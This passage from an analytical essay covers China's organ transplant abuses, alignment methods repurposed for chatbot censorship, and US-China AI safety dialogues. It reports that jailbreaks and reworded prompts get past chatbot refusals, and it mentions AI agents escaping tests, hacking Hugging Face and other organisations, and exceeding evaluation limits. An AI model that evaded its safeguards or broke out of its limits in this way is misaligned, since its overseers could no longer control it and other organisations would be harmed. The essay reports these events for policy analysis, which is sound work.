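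From 124,770 Chinese-language papers, the researchers selected 2,838 on heart and lung transplants. They used a program to search these for phrases suggesting the wrong order of events, then read the 310 papers it flagged. They found 71 with a problematic declaration of brain death, from 56 hospitals in 15 provinces, including 12 military hospitals. In one paper, the surgeons report that a donor's heart had turned purple and was beating weakly, and that it recovered its color and strength after they inserted a tube and assisted the donor's breathing, before they removed it.

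Robertson and Lavee infer that removing the heart killed these donors. The papers are strong evidence that the surgeons had not established death, which is itself a grave breach of medical ethics. They are weaker evidence that every donor's brain was still alive, because they don't report what had happened to the donors beforehand, and some may have been shot in the head. The 71 papers also can't show how common the practice was, since most operations never lead to a publication.

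The researchers collected papers published up to October 2020, but the latest of the 71 appeared in 2015. This could be because the practice stopped, or because surgeons became more careful about what they published, which Robertson and Lavee suggest may have happened.

The three studies are not fully independent, because Robertson worked on all of them and Lavee on two. The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an anti-communist organization where Robertson is a fellow, helped fund the 2022 study. However, the researchers published their code and the Chinese papers, so skeptics can check their interpretation.

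### The case for engagement

After the Hong Kong congress, three leaders of the society defended its approach in *The Transplantation Society Believes a Policy of Engagement Will Facilitate Organ Donation Reform* (O'Connell, Ascher and Delmonico, 2016). In *Engagement vs. isolationism*, Millis points out that China had built its transplant system in isolation, and that the rest of the world barely noticed how it had done so until the early 2000s. He also argues that some people can keep their distance while others stay in contact, as the businessman Armand Hammer did when he carried messages between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s.

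The history partly supports them. Chinese officials went from denying the practice to banning it, and even Robertson and colleagues consider foreign criticism a key reason for the reforms. The advice's contribution is much harder to judge, because the society was criticizing and advising at the same time.

Former presidents of the society have since written in an email that China's direction is "clearly altered" from past abuses. *New Developments in Organ Transplantation in China*, from ETAC, a coalition that campaigns against forced organ harvesting, quotes the email. The former presidents cited regulations that took effect in May 2024 and said these met the WHO's principles of transparency and oversight. But China had also issued transplant regulations in 2007, and its hospitals went on using prisoners' organs for years afterward, so new rules are fairly weak evidence of what surgeons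 do.

*Legal Framework on Organ Donation and Transplantation in China* (Nashan, Wang and Huang, 2026) is the fullest recent defense of the system, and was written by people who run it. Huang's co-authors are Björn Nashan, a transplant surgeon in Hefei, and Haibo Wang, who directs the allocation system. The three describe ethics committees that must approve each donation by a two-thirds majority, and a rule that doctors who remove or transplant organs may not declare the donor dead. China publishes annual reports and sends its figures to an international database, which they say makes its data as transparent as other countries'. That may be true of the totals, but no one can tell from them whether any particular donor was a prisoner.

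They also cite a criminal case as proof of oversight. Doctors in Anhui province removed a woman's liver and kidney after telling her family about a "national subsidy" of 200,000 yuan. In 2018 her son noticed that the donation form had no serial number or official stamp, and found that the donation office in Beijing had no record of her. One of the doctors allegedly offered him 460,000 yuan to keep quiet. He refused, and six medical workers were arrested. Her absence from the register helped expose the crime, but it was her son who caught the doctors, and a prisoner's family would have far less chance of doing the same.

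### Refusing Chinese research

*The Use of Executed Prisoners as a Source of Organ Transplants* describes two policies open to foreign doctors, who could reject all clinical data from China until the abuses ended or judge each study separately. The editors of the Journal of Clinical Investigation chose a version of the second, announcing that they would not consider any study of human transplants without evidence of the donor's free consent (Caplan, Rockman and Turka).

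In April 2022 the board of the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) decided to refuse all transplant research using organs or tissue from donors in China for its meetings, journals and registry. Holm, Fedson and colleagues (2022) explain in *International society for heart and lung transplantation statement on transplant ethics* that the board would review the ban every year until it had "independently obtained proof" that the use of prisoners' organs had ended. The society also told members not to train visiting surgeons unless someone could guarantee that the surgeons would never use prisoners' organs, whereas The Transplantation Society had accepted the trainee's own word.

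The ban also excludes honest hospitals. Even if the Wuhan surgeons had documented every donor's consent, they could not have presented their results. Supporters can reply that a reviewer in another country cannot reliably tell honest records from false ones. Sharif (2021), in *Why journals should stop publishing transplantation research from China*, adds that journals risk complicity if they keep publishing it.

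The statement's claim that China "stands alone in continuing" to support the practice systematically is less well supported. Lavee co-wrote the statement and two of the four sources it cites for this claim. One of those two is the study of brain death, which found no problematic paper published after 2015. The board had good reason to say that nobody had verified the reform, and that alone would have justified its demand for proof.

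The ban still applied to ISHLT's annual meeting in April 2025. In July 2026 the society replaced its statement with a set of general principles, and the announcement names no country (ISHLT, 2026). Reviewers now ask whether the society has "sufficient confidence" that a study is consistent with those principles. The society's *Implementation Framework* states that they don't certify the practices of any country or hospital (ISHLT, 2026). This seems closer to judging each study separately, although reviewers could still reject every Chinese study if none gave them enough confidence.

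American politicians have become less patient. In September 2025 the US health department said that America "must sever its ties with China's organ transplant system" (Fu, 2025, *HHS Calls on US to Cut Ties With China's Organ Transplant System*). In June 2026 a Senate committee advanced a bill on forced organ harvesting (Lantos Foundation, 2026). Cutting all ties would increase the pressure on China, but it would leave American doctors with nothing to offer in return for reform.

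### Who had checked the reform

Foreign medical bodies mostly based their approval on pre-arranged visits to a few transplant centers, according to Robertson and colleagues. The Chinese government chose what to publish, and nine of the twelve official transplant datasets the researchers identified were entirely closed to the public. The doctors who praised the reform were experts in transplantation, but that expertise didn't help them tell whether the figures were true.

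Others could then cite their approval as evidence. The *WMA Resolution on Organ Donation in Prisoners* (2024) quotes a statement by the Chinese Medical Association supporting the 2015 ban, but does not confirm that hospitals obey it. The World Medical Association (WMA) also removed the phrase "Organ Donation in China" from the resolution's title. Yet Nashan and colleagues write that the WMA acknowledged in 2024 that China had eliminated the use of prisoners' organs. A reader of their article could easily believe that the WMA had investigated, when it had only repeated what its Chinese member told it.

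Independent auditors could do a proper check without covering the whole country. They could choose hospitals at random, arrive without notice, and trace a sample of organs back to the donors' medical records, death certificates and families. Chinese officials say every organ is traceable, so they should have the necessary records. The Transplantation Society could have made such an audit a condition of holding its congress in Hong Kong, when Huang still wanted its approval.

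Checking whether the interior ministry has fixed its chatbot is easier than checking China's transplant reforms was for the doctors, although verifying AI agreements between countries is much harder. If the ministry reports that it has fixed all forty dangerous answers, researchers can ask the same questions again. They would have to test the version that citizens use, because the ministry could give them a safer one, and they should get a written guarantee of that access before the ministry announces their names.

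## Alignment methods used for censorship in Chinese chatbots

Developers can use the same methods to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent and to stop it from explaining what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The methods are therefore dual-use, meaning they can serve both protective and harmful ends. AI safety researchers have no way to teach them for protective use only, much as the Transplantation Society had no way to teach surgeons to transplant only volunteers' organs.

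Chinese companies already use alignment methods for both safety and censorship, because the law requires it. They must register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before the public can use it. By November 2025, companies had registered 611 generative AI services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

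### The three stages of control

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then train it to behave like an assistant and add further controls when they release it. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) examines how a censor could use each stage.

Developers filter the text before they first train a model. They use lists of forbidden words and websites, or a classifier, a smaller model that learns from labeled examples which documents to remove. A censor can use the same software that removes instructions for growing dangerous viruses to remove articles about the 1989 protests, changing only the examples. Filtering is expensive to redo because the developer has to train the model again. But it has the deepest effect, since a model can't reproduce a fact that was never in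 its training data unless someone supplies it later.

Filtering training data probably works less well for politics than for weapons. Few documents explain how to make a nerve agent, whereas political facts appear in news reports, biographies and even travel guides. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, consider it effectively impossible to remove everything objectionable from so much text. However, a state that controls the media can influence models it doesn't regulate, because their developers include its newspapers in the training data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the language of the question affected two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, whose answers were closer to Beijing's position when the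 question was in Chinese.

The next stage often relies on human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers higher. If raters consistently prefer a refusal to a recipe for poison, the chatbot learns to refuse such requests. The same process teaches it to refuse requests for an account of the protests if the raters' employer has told them to prefer those refusals.

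Some developers replace much of this human feedback with written principles. In Anthropic's version, a model criticizes and revises draft answers according to these principles, and the results guide further training. To use this method, a censor would only have to change the principles. Ball and Hackemann consider changes at this stage fairly shallow, since further training or a cleverly worded question can often undo them. But *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official messages in them.

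The cheapest way for a company to censor a chatbot is to filter conversations as they happen. It can put hidden instructions in front of every conversation, or check each question and answer with a word list or classifier. Ablove and colleagues studied such filters in five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They wrote 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and asked every version five times. They also intercepted the data passing between the companies' servers and their own browser, so they could see answers that the web page never displayed.

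When researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen who leads China, the server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the web page then replaced it with a content security warning. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, DeepSeek blocked 88, and ByteDance's Doubao blocked 14. The researchers counted only these external filters, not refusals that a model had learned in training, so Doubao isn't necessarily freer than the others.

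The filters that checked questions were very consistent, but those that checked answers blocked 349 questions at least once and only 29 of them all five times. A user could therefore sometimes get an answer by asking again.

### China's content rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The same sentence prohibits content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity, so companies have to block political criticism and terrorist propaganda under a single rule.

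The measures also require companies to write clear rules for the people who label training data and to explain those rules to inspectors. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment. A company that finds a user doing something illegal must act against the user, keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. The measures exempt models that developers don't offer to the public in mainland China, which matters for joint research with Chinese scientists.

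*Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (Language Log, 2024) reproduces a passage from a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that gives numbers the measures themselves don't contain. According to people familiar with the matter, the CAC required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives safe answers. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A chatbot also had to cut off anyone who asked improper questions three times in a row or five times in a day.

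A draft national standard from May 2024 required much less than the Journal's sources described. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that the draft required a bank of only 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate above 95% on the questions a model should refuse. Provincial regulators often wanted more than that, so the Journal's sources may have been describing what officials demanded in practice.

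The draft listed 31 risks in five categories, but the refusal test covered only two of those categories, political content and discrimination. Companies didn't have to try to trick the model, as a safety evaluator would. The draft also dropped an earlier document's instruction that developers watch for models that could copy themselves or help create biological and chemical weapons. Bit Wise concludes that political censorship was the regulators' main concern, which seems right, although the government may address weapons through other rules.

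The final version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), came into force on 1 November 2025. Companies must sample each source of training data and reject any source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must train and test the people who label data, and at least one reviewer must approve every label meant to make the model safer. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions but answer all others.

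DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, all helped draft the standard. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that an earlier version combined internationally recognized risks, such as leaks of personal data, with rules on how to answer questions about China's political system. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security. A foreign expert who agrees to help with "AI safety" in China should therefore ask for the list of risks.

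### How often the chatbots refuse

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

Some of the answers were worse than a refusal, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

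Pan and Xu can't prove that regulation caused the difference, since Chinese companies also use different training data. But the difference was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only one of the four released before the 2023 measures took effect. This is consistent with the rules having an effect, though ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its low refusal rate.

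*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests four Chinese and four American models with English requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. Each request has three versions that differ only in whether they are set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place.

| Setting of the request | Refusals by Chinese models | Refusals by American models |
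|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the researchers substituted Chinese cities. General caution can't explain the refusal, because the petition was the same. The American models also refused more often when the request was about China, but the difference was far smaller.

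The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to help organize people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to organize people in support of the government. This pattern resembles older Chinese censorship of social media, which tolerated some criticism but suppressed posts that could lead people to organize. But the chatbots are less selective, and refused 42% of requests that only criticized the government.

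In Chinese, the models often avoided a request without openly refusing it, for example by directing the user to official channels. Such replies made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so a study that counts only refusals will miss a good deal of censorship in the language most Chinese users speak.

Some chatbots from outside China are also censored. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) reports that when many models were asked about political figures, two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian. A refusal doesn't always indicate censorship, because the study also counted some replies in which a model had no information about the person.

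### Ball and Hackemann's argument

Ball and Hackemann, who work on AI and political science at LMU Munich, argue that researchers who improve alignment unintentionally help censors. Their paper won an award at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), according to LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026).

One premise in this debate is that alignment methods work for any goal. A common definition of alignment is making AI systems follow "human intentions and values", which doesn't specify whose. The Chinese standard is strong real-world evidence for this premise because it requires companies to use the same filters and labels for political content and ordinary harms.

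They then argue that governments can choose the goals by passing laws, and AI companies can do so by training the models. Their main example for companies is Elon Musk, who publicly promised to "fix" answers from his chatbot Grok that he disagreed with. Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. But after some of the changes it also praised Hitler, so being able to choose a goal doesn't guarantee precise control.

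Their third premise is that some of these actors already misuse the methods, and the evidence for this from China is strong. They also think the danger is growing. The share of people surveyed in six countries who use generative AI weekly rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025, a few companies make most of the leading models, and many governments are becoming more authoritarian. These trends make a censored chatbot more harmful, but they don't show that new alignment research makes censorship more effective. The argument also depends on that claim, which is its most doubtful part.

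Ball and Hackemann count a use of alignment as misuse if it meets either of two conditions:

- It violates internationally recognized human rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information.
- It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it.

Refusing to discuss the 1989 protests clearly meets the first condition. The definition alone does not settle harder cases, because refusing to give a recipe for poison also limits access to information. Ball and Hackemann cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which permits limits for the sake of public order "in a democratic society". A Chinese official could also appeal to public order, but would struggle to show that the limits meet the requirement of a democratic society. Ball and Hackemann accept that societies disagree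 about cases such as hate speech, and they intend the definition to cover only clear cases.

They want alignment research to continue, since unaligned chatbots have already contributed to suicides and could help terrorists. They propose that companies disclose how they align their models, at least to independent auditors, and that researchers develop tests for censorship that don't need a company's cooperation. They also want many competing models, better education for users, and more honest discussion of misuse in scientific papers. ICML tells authors that a stock sentence about social impact is enough in many cases.

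Outside tests are the most promising of these remedies for China, as the studies by Liu and Ablove and their colleagues show. Competition would help less, because every public chatbot there must follow the same rules and the government blocks many foreign ones. None of these remedies helps a researcher decide whether to accept an invitation from a ministry.

### Whether censors need better alignment

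China censored the internet long before it had chatbots. Its national filtering system, the Great Firewall, dates from the late 1990s, and by 2011 researchers had found keyword filters in the Chinese version of Skype. The government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, which required no alignment research. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that censors have other methods.

Chatbot companies still depend on the older methods. Ablove and colleagues argue that they have to, because alignment alone isn't reliable enough to satisfy a strict regulator. DeepSeek deletes answers while users are reading them, which it wouldn't need to do if the best published methods already gave censors everything they needed.

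The older methods are imprecise, however. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong. A company with more precise control over its chatbot could answer such questions and still satisfy the regulator. Better alignment might therefore make chatbots more useful to Chinese citizens for questions about medicine or travel, while making political censorship harder to notice.

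More precise censorship could also help the government learn about corruption and failed policies. Liu and colleagues point out that rulers get this information from public criticism, and lose it when chatbots refuse to help people criticize them. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests, three of the four Chinese models recognized 95% of political criticism as involving no organizing. An adviser could use this ability to reduce unnecessary refusals. That would let critics speak more freely, but it would also give the government a filter aimed more accurately at people who organize.

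Censors have the most to gain from making models' refusals more reliable. In a separate set of tests, Liu and colleagues used an automated search to reword the English political requests that Chinese models had refused, and the models then complied with 74.5% of them. Refusals of dangerous requests are also easy to bypass. In 2025 the American standards agency NIST found that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. The difference is too large to dismiss as bias, even though NIST belongs to a government that competes with China.

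DeepSeek therefore censored a good deal but did very little to stop determined criminals. Chinese regulators may be partly responsible, since the draft standard tested whether models refused direct political questions but didn't require testing with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. A foreign expert could help make the model more resistant to jailbreaks, but the same training would probably make its political censorship harder to get around too. Some people already see jailbreaks as a safeguard for freedom, like the virtual private networks that let citizens get around internet censorship. Whether fewer accidents would justify weakening that safeguard depends on the total risk.

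### Publishing a method and providing a service

Researchers published the basic method of training on human preferences in 2017, and Chinese engineers can read it as easily as anyone else, so an expert who refuses to explain it to a Chinese company withholds almost nothing. Publishing a method also helps opponents of censorship, who can study its weaknesses and look for ways around it.

Unlike a published paper, an adviser can examine a client's own model, find which disguised questions get past its filters, and correct the labels that caused the failure. Chinese companies evidently value this sort of help. Specialized agencies have sprung up to help them pass the government's ideological test, according to Woo's December 2025 Wall Street Journal report, *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*. The rules and basic methods were already public,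 so the agencies must be selling convenience or skill that companies can't easily get from reading. Their existence also suggests that a foreign adviser who refused would be fairly easy to replace for routine work, though perhaps not for the hardest problems.

How closely the work fits the censor's task matters more than whether the expert is paid. A researcher who publishes a ready-made filter for Chinese political speech, with instructions, could help censors more than a consultant who gives them one vague lecture.

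The researchers could limit what they give the interior ministry for its chatbot. A filter trained only to recognize instructions for making poisons won't block criticism of a banned party until someone retrains it. A general method for recognizing disguised requests would protect the public better, because criminals will invent new disguises, but the ministry could immediately use it to block political requests too. Monitoring software is riskier still under rules like China's, because a company that detects illegal activity must report the user to the authorities, and the law may treat political organizing as illegal.

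The researchers could also check for political side effects. Before repairing the forty dangerous answers, they could ask the chatbot a fixed set of harmless political questions, much as Pan and Xu did, and repeat them afterward in the language that citizens use. They should count evasive replies and false answers as well as refusals. If the chatbot answers fewer questions after the repair, either the repair was too broad or the ministry has added something of its own, and the researchers should find out which before continuing.

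## AI safety cooperation between Western scientists and China

Most Western scientists who cooperate with China on AI safety meet Chinese colleagues for a few days, discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and sign a statement asking governments and companies to prevent it. They never work on Chinese chatbots. In the interior ministry example, these meetings would count as scientific dialogue, which transfers much less skill than testing or repairing the ministry's model. The meetings matter mainly because some Chinese participants advise their government. Since May 2026, the American and Chinese governments have also been discussing some of the same dangers directly.

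### The scientists' dialogues

The best-known series of meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists started it in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. IDAIS lists four meetings up to 2025, and a fifth took place in London in April 2026.

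| Meeting | What the scientists called for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Global action on AI safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, 2024 | Proof from developers that their systems won't cross the red lines |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Red lines again, and research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, 2026 | Joint action by states against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

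The Venice proposals were the most demanding. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* says they would require companies building the most advanced systems to convince their own government that the systems won't cross red lines, which are things no AI system should ever do, such as copy itself without human approval. An international body could later set standards for checking this, and countries could close their markets to companies that didn't comply. The scientists had no power to make any government adopt the plan.

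In London, scientists warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could master some state-level hacking methods within a year (Tsinghua University, 2026). The forecast is unusually specific for a joint statement, and readers can check it in April 2027.

The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the London meeting, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. IDAIS's list of past meetings names hosts but not funders. The omission doesn't suggest anything improper, but the articles about Libya in 2007 showed how important funding information can be to readers, and one line at the end of each statement would provide it.

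Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, joined the Shanghai meeting in July 2025. On 24 July, just before the city's annual World AI Conference (WAIC), its Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, received him and other experts. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) shows the two men together. Chen said that AI was a strategic priority for Shanghai. The reception gave Hinton a chance to warn a powerful official, and it let the city host a Nobel laureate shortly before its conference.

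At the conference, Hinton proposed that each country do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. Countries could do this without letting foreigners into their laboratories, so it would avoid many of the problems that ended the nuclear exchanges.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the report's interim edition of May 2024. Anyone can read the report, which makes it more like a public paper than a service to any one government.

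Concordia AI, a Beijing organization, connects Chinese and foreign specialists. In July 2025 it published a framework, written with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, for managing the risks of the most advanced models. It also runs an English newsletter about AI safety in China.

Other contacts are older and less public. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts on AI and national security. Diplomats call such meetings "track II" because the participants don't speak for their governments and can explore ideas that officials can't yet endorse.

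### How close the Chinese scientists are to the state

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions, not a new agency for governing AI. It represents China abroad and advises the Chinese government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds CnAISDA's leaders credible when they say they have the government's support, but calls their exact relationship with the government unclear.

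The leading figures of the body that presents China's position to foreigners include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet; and Yao. Yao also helps lead the scientists' dialogues. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him as a signatory of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements and as dean of two Tsinghua institutions.

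Ideas about AI risk have reached the top of the Chinese government. In April 2025 the scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, on AI. According to Concordia's *Special Edition* on the Shanghai conference, he told attendees there three months later that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

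These connections are a good reason to attend. A foreign scientist who convinces Yao has convinced someone the government listens to, whereas an independent critic in China may have no influence on policy. But the connections make it hard to know whether a Chinese participant is giving a personal opinion or an official one. Visitors should probably assume that anything they say may reach the government, as the American physicists who visited China's weapons laboratories had to.

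### The government talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

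AI accidents over the summer gave Western and Chinese scientists more to discuss. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models compromised three other organizations the same month, and that Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that later exceeded the limits of safety evaluations.

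On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterward that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington.

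At the end of the visit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement. The next day both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but neither accepted any limit on what it could build. The two governments also agreed to continue the dialogue in November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text called it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

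A channel between American and Chinese officials could still be very useful. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese electricity network. Chinese officials see an attack from American servers and have to decide whether Washington ordered it. If American officials call within the hour to explain the accident and how to block the agents, China is less likely to retaliate. This resembles the argument for locks on Soviet missiles.

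Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that the two sides don't need to trust each other before setting up the system, only to recognize that they share vulnerabilities. That seems right, but using the system requires someone to answer. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, pointed out that the plan also leaves out private companies. In the electricity example, the company would know about the escape before the government did, so it would have to alert Washington before Washington could call Beijing.

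By November the plans were a little more specific. Bessent said on the 10th that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

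Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, but in the same sentence he spoke only of "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The second version would be a much weaker promise, because it might allow a drone to choose its own target in a small skirmish.

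China's official account mentions neither version. In it, Xi calls for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026)). Neither Bessent nor the Chinese account described a separate round of the AI dialogue. Trump opposed global rules for AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), and his administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days earlier. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

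### Four ways cooperation could backfire

Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of technical safety research rivals can share. They distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue the same goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. Hinton's proposal in Shanghai is mostly coordination. A joint test of a new model would be collaboration and would expose each side to the other far more.

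They identify four risks:

- The research makes everyone's AI more capable, including in dangerous ways.
- It helps the rival catch up or get ahead.
- It reveals secrets about other sensitive technology, such as weapons or power grids.
- It gives the rival an opportunity for sabotage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

The first risk is that safety research can also make AI systems more capable, which researchers call a capability externality. For example, training on human feedback teaches a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also improve the model's performance. If a Chinese company had learned the method at a safety workshop, it could have used it to make its product more capable as well as safer. A country that is ahead in AI would lose part of its lead, and a government that thinks AI is advancing too fast might not want the research done at all.

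The table summarizes how Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research.

| Area | More capable AI for everyone | Gains for the rival | Exposed secrets | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems or computing | Unlikely | Mostly avoidable | Possible | Possible, by hiding a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols: written standards and procedures | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | No direct route, but countries can skew standards |
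| Infrastructure: shared software and computers | Possible | Possible, but hard to hide | Possible | Especially vulnerable |
| Evaluations: measuring what models can do | Mostly indirect | Possible | Depends on the subject | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, but they don't rule out the other two. Work on protocols is easier because the participants mostly write down what they all already know, and verification is easier because a country can confirm a claim without learning much else.

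Their own reasoning seems to favor protocols over verification, because verification carries risks of exposure and sabotage. They apparently rank the two together because they think careful design can control those risks. They assess only the dangers of cooperation and leave its benefits to later research, so cooperation in an area they rate as safe could accomplish very little.

Some of the paper's authors, including Bengio, have a stake in the answer. Siddiqui and another author work at the Safe AI Forum, which co-hosts the scientists' dialogues (IDAIS), and an IDAIS meeting had already recommended cooperation on verification. Their stake doesn't make the analysis wrong, and the paper explains its reasoning clearly enough for a skeptic to dispute each step.

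### Checking a training run

Suppose the United States and China agree to report every training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. China declares that a run at one data center stayed below the threshold, and an American inspector has to confirm it.

The inspector needs only a yes or no answer about how much computing a run used. Knowing this doesn't show anyone how to build a better model, so the first two risks are small. Bucknall and colleagues compare this kind of inspection to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign planes photograph their territory, but only with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. The two governments could agree on a device that records the total computing and nothing about the model.

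Protecting secrets is a bigger problem, because an inspector who walks through the building will see the chips and the guards. Designers of a device that reads the chips directly may also need to know how the chips work, which neither country wants to explain. Some researchers have proposed devices that don't depend on the details of the chip and would reveal less.

If engineers from both countries design the device, one side could secretly add a backdoor that makes it report a low number. Publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws would make this harder. China could also tamper with the device after installation, so the inspectors would want a second method, such as spot checks on chip shipments.

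The main weakness of verification is that the technology is at an early stage. Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for verifying computing as nascent, and say that mathematical proofs about a model's behavior aren't yet adequate for language models. That is a reason to work on verification together now, because each government will trust a device more if its own engineers helped to design it, and sharing methods that don't work yet carries little risk.

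### Testing for weapons knowledge

A joint test of whether models can help someone make a biological weapon would address a danger that both governments recognize, but such a test is among the hardest things for them to share.

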